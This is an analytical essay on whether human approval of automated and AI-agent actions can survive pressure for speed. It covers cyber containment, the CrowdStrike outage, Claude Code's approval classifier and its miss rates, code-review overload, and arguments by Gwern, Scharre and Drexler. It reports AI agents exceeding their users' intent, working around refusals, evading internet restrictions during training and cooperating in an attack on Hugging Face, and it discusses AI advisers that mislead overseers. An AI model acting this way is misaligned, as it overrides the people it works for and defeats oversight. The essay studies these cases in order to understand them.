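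At a 99 per cent success rate, automatic containment would be worthwhile even for the production server in the example. Yet Microsoft is more careful with servers that a whole company depends on, such as those that check everyone's logins. AvivSharon (2025) writes in *Automatic attack disruption* that Defender blocks only the network functions an attacker is using on such a server, because full isolation could disrupt the business. This lowers *C* without requiring more certainty. If a false containment cost $5 million, automatic containment would not be worthwhile even at 99 per cent. That figure is also an average, and the success rate may be lower on unusual machines.

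Being able to reverse the action also lowers *C*. If the $500,000 cost comes from the server being offline for ten hours, releasing it after six minutes reduces the cost to $5,000 and the threshold from 91 to 9 per cent. But an analyst has to be available within those six minutes, and might have been able to approve the containment almost as quickly. Later review therefore doesn't always need fewer people than approval, but it does limit what the intruder can do while the analyst is deciding.

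*L* depends on how quickly the analyst answers and the intruder moves. If the analyst answers in five minutes and the intruder needs 29 minutes to reach another machine, waiting may cost very little. With *L* at $500, the threshold for the laptop rises to 50 per cent. A much faster intruder could raise *L* for the server to $500,000, but the threshold there would still be 50 per cent. The same attack can therefore justify cutting off a laptop at once but asking a person before cutting off the server.

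*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could deliberately trigger alerts to make a company's automated defences lock out legitimate users. The confidence score is then a poor guide, because the attacker is trying to raise it. The company can limit how many accounts the software may disable in an hour without approval, and exempt the accounts that administrators need to undo its mistakes. Trading firms use similar preset limits to stop a faulty program before its errors add up.

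### DARPA's contests in automatic repair

Containing an intruder does not fix the flaw that let them in. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has held two contests to test whether software can repair such flaws by itself.

Seven computer systems competed without human help in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, repair its own copies and attack its rivals' copies. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won $2 million. The rules discouraged hasty repairs, because a repaired program was unavailable for one round and lost points if it ran slowly or failed. Mayhem then came last in a contest against human hacking teams. The programs ran on a simplified operating system made for the event, so the result was weak evidence of how such systems would handle ordinary software.

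The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. Many of the competitors' tools relied on large language models. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won $4 million. DARPA reported that the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied repairs for 11. A task cost about $152 on average, and a repair took about 45 minutes.

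The systems submitted repairs without approval, but the people who maintain the real software can still decide whether to accept them. If a repair takes 45 minutes to produce, half an hour of human checking less than doubles the total time. While a person examines the repair, a company can automatically block connections to the vulnerable program, since blocking is quick and reversible.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

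On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike automatically sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software, Falcon. The update was a routine file describing new attack behaviour to look for. It made Falcon read a 21st item of data when the program had supplied only 20, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checks had let the file through because they also contained an error. The crashes were neither a cyberattack nor the result of Falcon responding to one.

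CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

The review after the action was fairly quick and reached the right conclusion, but withdrawing the file only protected computers that had not yet installed it. Many of the computers that had installed it crashed each time they started, before they could download the correction. Staff had to restart them in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand, often one computer at a time. Containment can fail in the same way if it cuts off the system analysts need to reverse it, which is a good reason for Defender to keep isolated machines connected to the Defender service.

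Customers could already delay new versions of the Falcon program, but that setting did not cover files of this kind. After the crashes, CrowdStrike added more tests and began to release such files in stages, starting with a small group of machines. It also gave customers more control over when the files arrive. If the first stage had reached 1 per cent of the computers that crashed, and CrowdStrike had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. However, machines in the later groups wait longer for protection against new kinds of attack.

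## What has happened to approval in AI agents that replan

In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default setting of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Until then, the agent asked its user before running most commands or changing a file. On most of the company's individual and team plans, a second AI model now judges risky actions instead. Anthropic reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approved 97 per cent of the requests, which suggested that many were clicking without reading. It did not say that approval was too slow to meet a deadline.

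Much of the published data on replanning agents concerns coding, and some of the most detailed figures come from companies that sell the agents. Software is easier to check and undo than most work, because people can run it and restore the old version if it fails. Results may differ for agents in law or medicine.

### How an agent asks for permission

Claude Code offers most of the usual methods of handling approval in one product. In manual mode, the agent shows the user a command and waits for a yes or no. The user can add harmless commands, such as one that formats code, to a list of commands the agent may run without asking. The user can also turn off approval requests altogether, or confine the agent to a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach.

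Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the second model works. Auto mode always lets the agent read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can later compare the old and new versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the second model, called a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the action again and reasons at more length before making a final decision.

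The classifier receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and found that the classifier did worse on one test when they were included. A person who approves a plan usually reads the agent's explanation, which might mislead them in the same way.

| Method | If the person says nothing | Form of control |
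|---|---|---|
| Request for each action | The agent waits | Approval |
| Request for each plan | The agent waits | Approval of a group of actions |
| List of allowed commands | Listed commands run, others wait | Preset limits, with approval for the rest |
| Automatic approval of everything | Every action runs | A veto, if somebody is watching |
| Second model | Actions the model accepts run | Preset limits |
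| Sandbox | Everything possible inside it runs | Preset limits |

Anthropic describes the classifier as a substitute for a human approver. People write its rules beforehand, but no person approves the action itself. Anthropic supplies more than twenty rules, such as one against mass deletion of cloud storage, and users can change them. Unlike a spending cap, these rules need interpretation, so the classifier can misapply them.

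If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for approval, or ends the run if no user is available.

Users can also set limits that restrict very little. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or a similar language, which Anthropic says is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. For these users, auto mode restored a check they had given up.

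### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined usage while manual approval was still the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

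Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, a shift from approval to a veto. The figures are consistent with that, but other explanations are possible. Users who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse. Turns without approval may also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an exceptionally heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

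Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32 per cent), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. The interruptions therefore show that people were paying some attention, but not that they would have stopped a harmful command in time.

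Claude Code also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 11 per cent of those stops, it asked for approval or confirmation. Stopping helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that misclassifies an unsafe command as safe has no reason to ask.

The study also looked at 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person appeared to be involved in 73 per cent of them, but Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true share is probably lower. The measured share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones. About 8,000 of the actions, or 0.8 per cent, appeared irreversible, though some may have been simulations.

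### People and a classifier judging the same commands

Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request, using 1,053 testers whom a research vendor had hired for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

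| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89 per cent. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 per cent, because the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed.

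Tiredness explains some of the poor result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Since they missed about five in six even at the start, asking them less often would not alone have made their approval reliable.

The testers had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's code in a test environment. A developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product. A catch rate alone can make a classifier look better than it is, since one that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. However, in an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the classifier blocked only 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones.

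The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes, missing 17 per cent of the 52 cases Anthropic had collected in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully checked every action. It still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

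Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety software had flagged. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of sessions in auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

### What an agent does after a refusal

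When a person refuses an action, a replanning agent can look for another way to reach its goal. Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, described this problem to The Register in June 2026. According to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, he said that an agent asked to upgrade a database may consider deleting it a valid step, and that if somebody refuses without explaining why, the agent tries other means to the same end. Amazon got much better results when it told the agent the reason, for example that the step would affect a live system.

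One of Anthropic's cases shows how a harmless plan can become harmful after a setback. Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the user could decide what to do next. A user asked to approve only the first plan would not have known about the second.

This also makes it hard to know how far an earlier approval extends. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" wants a tidier code change, but has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. This mistake is less likely when an approval names the permitted action rather than only the goal.

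### When finished work outgrows the reviewers

People can also let an agent work freely and then check its code. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues can examine before anyone merges it into the shared code. This amounts to approval if nobody can merge the change without a reviewer's consent. Otherwise the change can be merged before any person has looked at it.

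He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as involving AI.

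| | Before or early in AI adoption | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times the earlier level, though AI may not account for the whole increase. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that AI had raised output to about 1.5 times its earlier level.

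The company's total volume of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If 100 pull requests a month had grown to 310, the number with a human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, and the number with no human review would have risen about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by 6 percentage points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. These figures are evidence against a sudden rise in obvious errors, but they do not show that review remained as good as before. A careless reviewer can keep the merge rate high by approving everything. A reversal happens only after somebody notices a problem, and the reversal rate leaves out undiscovered security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain.

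The study also can't show whether an approval without a comment was informed. About half of pull requests received such an approval throughout the study. Some reviewers may have read the code closely and found nothing to say, while others may have approved it immediately. By the end of the study, the median reviewer gave about twice as many of these approvals as at the start, but still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

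He and colleagues studied a single company with unusually generous access to AI, so other companies may not change as much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80 per cent of pull requests without traceable AI use received a formal review from another person. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traceable AI use, but this gap disappeared when the paper weighted the results by contributor.

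Much of the difference may therefore come from who used AI. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without an explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments on average than those written by people, though pull requests from all five were merged faster. The paper suggests that the agents may have received simpler tasks, which would make quick approval less worrying.

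### Two hundred approvals or five

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in one run and a person spends 20 seconds on each request. The requests take about 67 minutes in total. If the person instead approves five changes of plan and spends three minutes on each, the total is 15 minutes. In an eight-hour day without breaks, one person could supervise 7 runs the first way and 32 the second, before allowing for the queues that form when several agents ask at once.

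The delay before the user answers is often a bigger problem than the demand on their attention. If the user is doing other work and takes ten minutes to notice each request, 200 requests hold up the agent for more than 33 hours, while five hold it up for 50 minutes.

Choosing which actions need approval can save almost as much time. If 140 of the 200 actions only read files, the other 60 take 20 minutes to examine. If only ten could cause serious damage, a person could spend a minute on each and finish in ten minutes. Those ten are hard to find, and a list of commands can miss them because the same command may be harmless in a test folder and destructive on a live server.

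People seem to engage more with plans than with single actions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, but only 3 per cent of its requests to take single actions. This shows that approval is not always a formality when people have something substantial to judge. It doesn't show that they are better at catching dangers, since a user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different design. The main weakness of plan approval is that circumstances can change after the person has agreed. Also requiring separate approval for each irreversible action would address this.

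### What is lost while an agent waits

Most coding agents lose time when they wait for a person, but they have no hard deadline. Nuro, a self-driving company, lets research agents work overnight and return finished pull requests for review by morning. If such an agent asked a question at 1 a.m. and got no answer until 8 a.m., it would lose seven hours unless it could work on something else.

The pressure in the company He and colleagues studied came from a target its managers had set. The managers could have allowed more time to reach it, or set a second target for the share of changes that people reviewed. A rival that ships products sooner may make such choices costly, but it rarely determines the minute by which someone must approve a particular change.

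There are exceptions. An agent that defends a network may have to act before an intruder reaches the next machine. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer (*Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want*, 2026) that AI lets the company respond to threats far faster than people could. An agent that trades on short-lived prices faces a race deadline, and one that controls moving machinery may face a hard deadline.

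These exceptions concern particular actions, so they do not justify removing approval from everything the agent does. A security agent may need to isolate a laptop immediately but still have time to ask for approval before deleting the laptop's files.

### The Hugging Face incident in July 2026

A lot can happen before later review finds a mistake. From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and then moved to contain them.

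People therefore traced the attack to its source nine days after it began and a week after it ended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test had joined the attack. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Reading them all at 20 seconds each would take about 389 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work.

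Later review identified the agents involved and gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its controls, but it came too late to stop the attack. An agent's mistake in its own copy of some code can be corrected nine days later because the old version still exists, but nobody can undo what an intruder has seen in another company's systems. To stop the attack, reviewers would have needed an alarm within minutes and a way to stop all the agents at once, which would have made later review more like a veto.

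### Rules that keep a person's approval

Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* has required a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Developers must treat all AI-generated code as unverified and remain accountable for it.

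The same document is meant to speed up software development. It tells the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, to automate testing and deployment as much as is practical and to let small teams make more decisions. The Pentagon has therefore kept approval for changes where a mistake could do serious harm, while trying to remove delays elsewhere.

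The rule applies to changes in code, so it doesn't require a person to approve each command that an agent runs while writing them. It also depends on somebody correctly recognising which functions are critical. A reviewer could formally comply by clicking "approve" after a few seconds, but that is harder to defend because, according to MeriTalk, reviewers must look for security vulnerabilities, logical errors, subtle bugs and other problems before the code goes into use. Teams must also record which AI models and versions they used, which helps with later review.

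Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers a wider range of systems but requires approval less often. It says people must be able to effectively oversee "high-risk" AI, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and regulated products. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much. A company could meet these requirements by letting overseers veto the system's actions and review them afterwards, if those checks suited the risk.

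The article requires approval in the strict sense only for AI systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. There are exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026 in most cases. A law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A typical coding agent is not high-risk, so Article 14 will not usually apply to it even then.

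### The case against relying on approval

Brandwine doubts that human approval is the best safeguard for agents. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his argument that people's attention fades when they make the same decision repeatedly. He compares this to hospital staff who respond to every alarm at first but stop reacting after enough false ones. A person who approves an agent's actions several times a minute may stop paying attention in the same way, and nobody notices until something goes wrong.

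The test with paid testers supports Brandwine's conclusion, as does the earlier experience of Patriot crews who trusted their system too much. His own evidence comes mainly from Amazon's experience and from comparisons with other fields. Amazon sells tools for controlling agents by other means, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

His alternative is to set permissions automatically and give each agent its own identity, so that the logs distinguish the agent's actions from an employee's. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, proposes that an agent should have at most the same permissions as the person using it, and often far fewer, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*. The "far fewer" part matters most, because a database administrator is usually allowed to delete a database, and an agent with all of her permissions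 could delete it too.

In Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*, Marc Brooker, another senior Amazon engineer, describes the company's approach as keeping people "on the loop". But the managers he describes decide beforehand what an agent may do and which data it may use, so they control it through preset limits rather than a veto.

Such limits do not depend on a person staying alert, but somebody has to foresee what the agent might do, which is harder when it can make a new plan after each setback. The limits also have to work across all of a company's systems. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Observer that the industry had not fully solved this for companies whose agents run on several providers' platforms. She also advised customers to have the controls tested independently when one provider supplies both the agents' platform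 and its safeguards.

It is unclear whether Amazon has brought approval back for some work. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relayed a Financial Times report that, after several outages, junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements were false, that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and that AI-written code had caused none of them.

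Brandwine's criticism is most convincing for routine requests that arrive all day. The Pentagon's rule covers a smaller group of changes, and a reviewer can take hours over each one without missing a deadline. But if agents produce many more of those changes, reviewers could face the same overload as the company that He and colleagues studied. The Pentagon would then have to train more reviewers, accept fewer changes or let the quality of approval fall.

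## The argument that speed will remove human approval, premise by premise

People who expect approval to disappear usually argue from competition. Machines keep getting faster while a person's answer takes as long as it ever did, so whoever stops asking gains an advantage. Applied to AI agents, the argument has four premises:

1. Agents will revise their plans faster than people can review them.
2. Those who wait for a person will lose to those who do not.
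3. No other arrangement keeps informed approval at an acceptable cost.
4. Those who could require approval will not hold to the requirement.

If all four premises are true, human approval will disappear. If one is false in a given field, that field doesn't support the argument, although approval can still disappear there for other reasons. Claude Code's users, for instance, were clicking through requests that had no deadline.

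### Who makes the argument

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to giving information, as a map service does, while people approve and carry out every action. Gwern expects users of such "tool" AIs to lose to users of agents, partly because of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps come to take up most of the time.

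Suppose an agent needs 10 minutes to work out a new plan and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it. Dropping approval would cut the cycle from 20 minutes to 10, making it twice as fast. If a better model then plans in one minute, dropping approval would cut the cycle from 11 minutes to one, making it 11 times as fast. Faster planning therefore increases the incentive to remove the person, even though approval takes no longer than before.

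Gwern adds that people get worse at supervising as machines improve. In "advanced chess", where players consult chess programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves, and later picked among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. This part of the argument would apply even without time pressure.

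Gwern accepts that legal rules and fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption" of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that human approval will disappear, because the pressure can last for decades without succeeding.

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applies similar reasoning to war. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described an "arms race in speed", in which armed forces automate, even if they are uncomfortable doing so, because they fear their rivals will. He imagines swarms of thousands of drones on each side, adapting to each other faster than anyone can follow. The result could be a "flash war" that escalates the way prices fell in the Flash Crash.

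*Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), a notice of the interview from his think tank, CNAS, says we are "hurtling toward" a point at which combat outpaces human control. Scharre himself said this might take several decades. He also said that militaries can choose how to use the technology, and that it would probably still be worth keeping people in control even if AI reasoned better than they did.

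In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) accepts only part of the argument. He expects competition to favour AI control of fast "tactical" actions such as guiding missiles and trading, but sees little reason for leaders to hand over strategic decisions. He also distinguishes three roles that people can have in AI research: participating in the work, guiding it by setting objectives and judging results, and monitoring it so that they can intervene. Only participation has to slow the research down, because guidance and monitoring can happen outside the research loop.

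### Premise 1: agents will replan faster than people can review

An agent usually takes many actions for each change of plan. The earlier example, a run with 200 actions and five changes of plan, averaged 40 actions per change. This ratio is only an illustration, because Anthropic's published figures count tool calls and turns, not changes of plan. At that ratio, the Elasticsearch agent, which took about 360 actions an hour, would change its plan about nine times an hour. A reviewer who spent three minutes on each change would be busy for about 27 minutes an hour.

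One objection is that agents will speed up. If this one worked ten times as fast, it would produce 90 plans an hour, which would take at least four and a half people to review. Approving plans instead of actions greatly reduces the work, but that reduction happens only once, and agents may keep getting faster.

However, a faster agent does not necessarily have more plans to revise. A repair that needs five plans needs five whether the agent takes an hour or six minutes, and the reviewer spends 15 minutes on the repair either way. The reviewer's workload grows only if people give the agent more work. That happened at the software company studied by He and colleagues, where the number of code changes tripled, but managers had asked for the increase and could have asked for less.

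Plans also differ in how long they take to understand, so fewer requests do not always mean less work for the reviewer. An agent that works alone for a week may present a single plan that needs an hour of study.

When an opponent is also replanning, the number of plans no longer depends on the task. In Scharre's example, each swarm changes its plan in response to the other's latest change, so the faster both sides are, the more plans there are to review. A defender facing an intruder run by AI has the same problem. The premise is therefore true of single actions in most of the work agents do, but it is true of plans mainly where somebody is reacting to them or where people have assigned more work than they can check.

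### Premise 2: those who wait will lose

Scharre recalls that Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals used "Terminators" that made faster but worse decisions. The answer depends on how bad the decisions are and how much a slower side can still achieve.

Suppose a machine gains *G* when it decides correctly and loses *L* when it makes a mistake, which happens in a share *e* of cases. A person makes no mistakes but answers in time for only a share *s* of the opportunities. The machine does better on average when

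(1 − e) × G − e × L > s × G

Suppose a machine makes one wrong decision in a hundred and a person makes none. If every opportunity disappears before the person can answer, waiting for approval is better only when the loss from a mistake is more than 99 times the usual gain. If 80 per cent of the opportunities remain after the wait, the threshold falls to 19 times. If all of them remain, the machine never does better. In practice, people also make mistakes, which shifts the comparison in the machine's favour.

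An answer that comes after a hard deadline or a race deadline is usually useless. Where waiting only makes an action somewhat less useful, human approval is worth the delay even if mistakes would do only moderate harm. For most coding agents, waiting has only this effect.

Good limits make speed more attractive because they reduce *L*. A trading firm with a reliable cap on its orders can let its program act alone because the worst mistake is small. Gwern attributes Knight Capital's losses to the fact that no high-frequency firm can put many people in its loops and stay profitable. That explains why nobody approved each order, but the firm could have connected its position limit to an automatic stop without losing any races to other traders.

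What counts as losing also depends on what customers and governments reward. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), the former Homeland Security official Nick Reese suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether they run on time and do not crash. If customers would leave an AI company after an accident, the company would lose less by being slow.

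Scharre says that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield", but armed forces seldom find out what works until they fight. A market maker with slow software loses money the same day, whereas a general in peacetime has to guess whether a rival would gain from removing human approval, and may remove it first in case the rival would. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine, which cites adversaries' progress in AI as a reason for possible full autonomy, relies on such a guess. So approval can disappear because leaders believe this premise, even if it is false.

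For strategic decisions, where stakes are higher and urgency is usually lower, Drexler answers that an AI system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options and leave the choice to a person. This is convincing when a leader has days to decide. Drexler also says that a leader under time pressure could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". That would keep human approval, but the choice might not be informed, as when a president has six minutes to respond to a nuclear warning.

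### Premise 3: nothing else keeps informed approval affordable

People can reduce the time and effort that approval takes without giving it up. They can require approval only for risky actions, review requests in batches, approve plans rather than individual actions, or use AI to help them judge.

Requiring human approval only for risky actions saves the most time when few actions are dangerous, but something has to identify those actions. Flagging them with software is not enough if the person then treats the request like any other. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment had approved most of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, so sending them those commands without a warning would have stopped far fewer than the classifier did. A request that explained the danger might have stopped more, but the experiment did not test one.

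Batching reduces interruptions. If a reviewer answers once an hour, a request that arrives at a random moment waits half an hour on average, which is acceptable for an agent that has other work to do. The reviewer can also notice when several requests are parts of one change. But the reviewer still has to make as many judgements, and a long list makes skimming more likely, as when a Citigroup trader overrode 711 warnings at once.

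Plan approval seems to engage people more, as Claude Code's users showed, but irreversible steps still need approval of their own.

AI assistance has the most experimental evidence behind it, and the results are mixed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) trained a model at OpenAI to criticise code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone but reported fewer bugs that did not exist, so their main contribution was to filter out the model's false reports.

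Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about a story they could not read. Two AI models that had read it argued for different answers. People chose correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without one. An engineer who cannot read everything her agent has read is in a similar position. The participants' task was easier than hers in one respect, because they had only two answers to choose from and a second model always argued against the wrong one.

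*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Working together tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make it worse when the AI was better. The losses appeared mainly in decision-making tasks, and approval is such a task. These experiments predate today's agents, which are better at many of the tasks.

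The findings support Gwern's point about chess more than the point about speed. Assistance can make approval better informed, but as AI improves, the person may still lower the average quality of decisions. This objection to human approval is weaker when the person has information the machine lacks, like the engineer who knows that a server holds customers' orders. It is also weaker when the concern is that the machine itself has gone wrong, because a system pursuing the wrong goal could score well on average and still need somebody to stop it.

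An AI assistant can also mislead the person it helps. Gwern relays the researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out a proposal's main drawback or make the proposal look as attractive as possible. Drexler suggests rewarding an AI adviser for how good its advice would be if followed, not for getting people to follow it. Suppose one proposal is worth 10 if adopted and people adopt it half the time, while another is worth 7 and people adopt it nine times in ten. An adviser rewarded for actual results averages 5 from the first and 6.3 from the second, so it learns to offer the second, more appealing proposal. An adviser rewarded for what its advice would be worth if adopted offers the first, which is better. Drexler admits that competition for users may favour the appealing adviser anyway.

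Drexler also expects AI systems that check each other to be a strong safeguard, because he thinks collusion between them would be fragile. The Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, gives some reason to doubt this. But those agents came from one company and were working in the same test, while Drexler has in mind diverse systems with opposed tasks. A reviewer is probably safer using an assistant built on a different model from the agent's.

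None of these methods helps when a person has only seconds. For missiles at close range and for trading races, the premise is true. For agents doing ordinary work, companies can usually wait for informed approval of the few decisions that matter most, though identifying those decisions is still hard.

Scharre also argues that a battle cannot be paused the way a market can, a point he had made earlier in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). An exchange can halt runaway trading because every order goes through its computers, but no one has that power over two armies. One side can still limit its own weapons, for example by making them stop after a set number of attacks until a person renews permission. Such a pause does little harm when an attack can wait, but it could be fatal when a gun is defending a ship.

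### Premise 4: nobody will hold to the requirement

Human approval has survived for nuclear launch, and the Air Force brought it back for Patriot, but Anthropic removed it as the default in Claude Code. Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns AI companies slowing the development of their models. This evidence is relevant to whether organisations in a race will accept a delay for safety, although slowing development is different from requiring approval for an agent's actions.

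OpenAI paused or delayed work several times. In August, according to its *Path to Astra*, it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and other work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

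In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole AI industry to slow down. The essay, which links to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, gives two reasons: AI was speeding up the development of more AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents might do. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development among democratic countries, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter because a company that slows down needs to know that its rivals are doing the same. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

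Huamani and Chan list competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to agreeing on a slower pace. In September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were still no new laws or real enforcement, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's copy of an Axios article.

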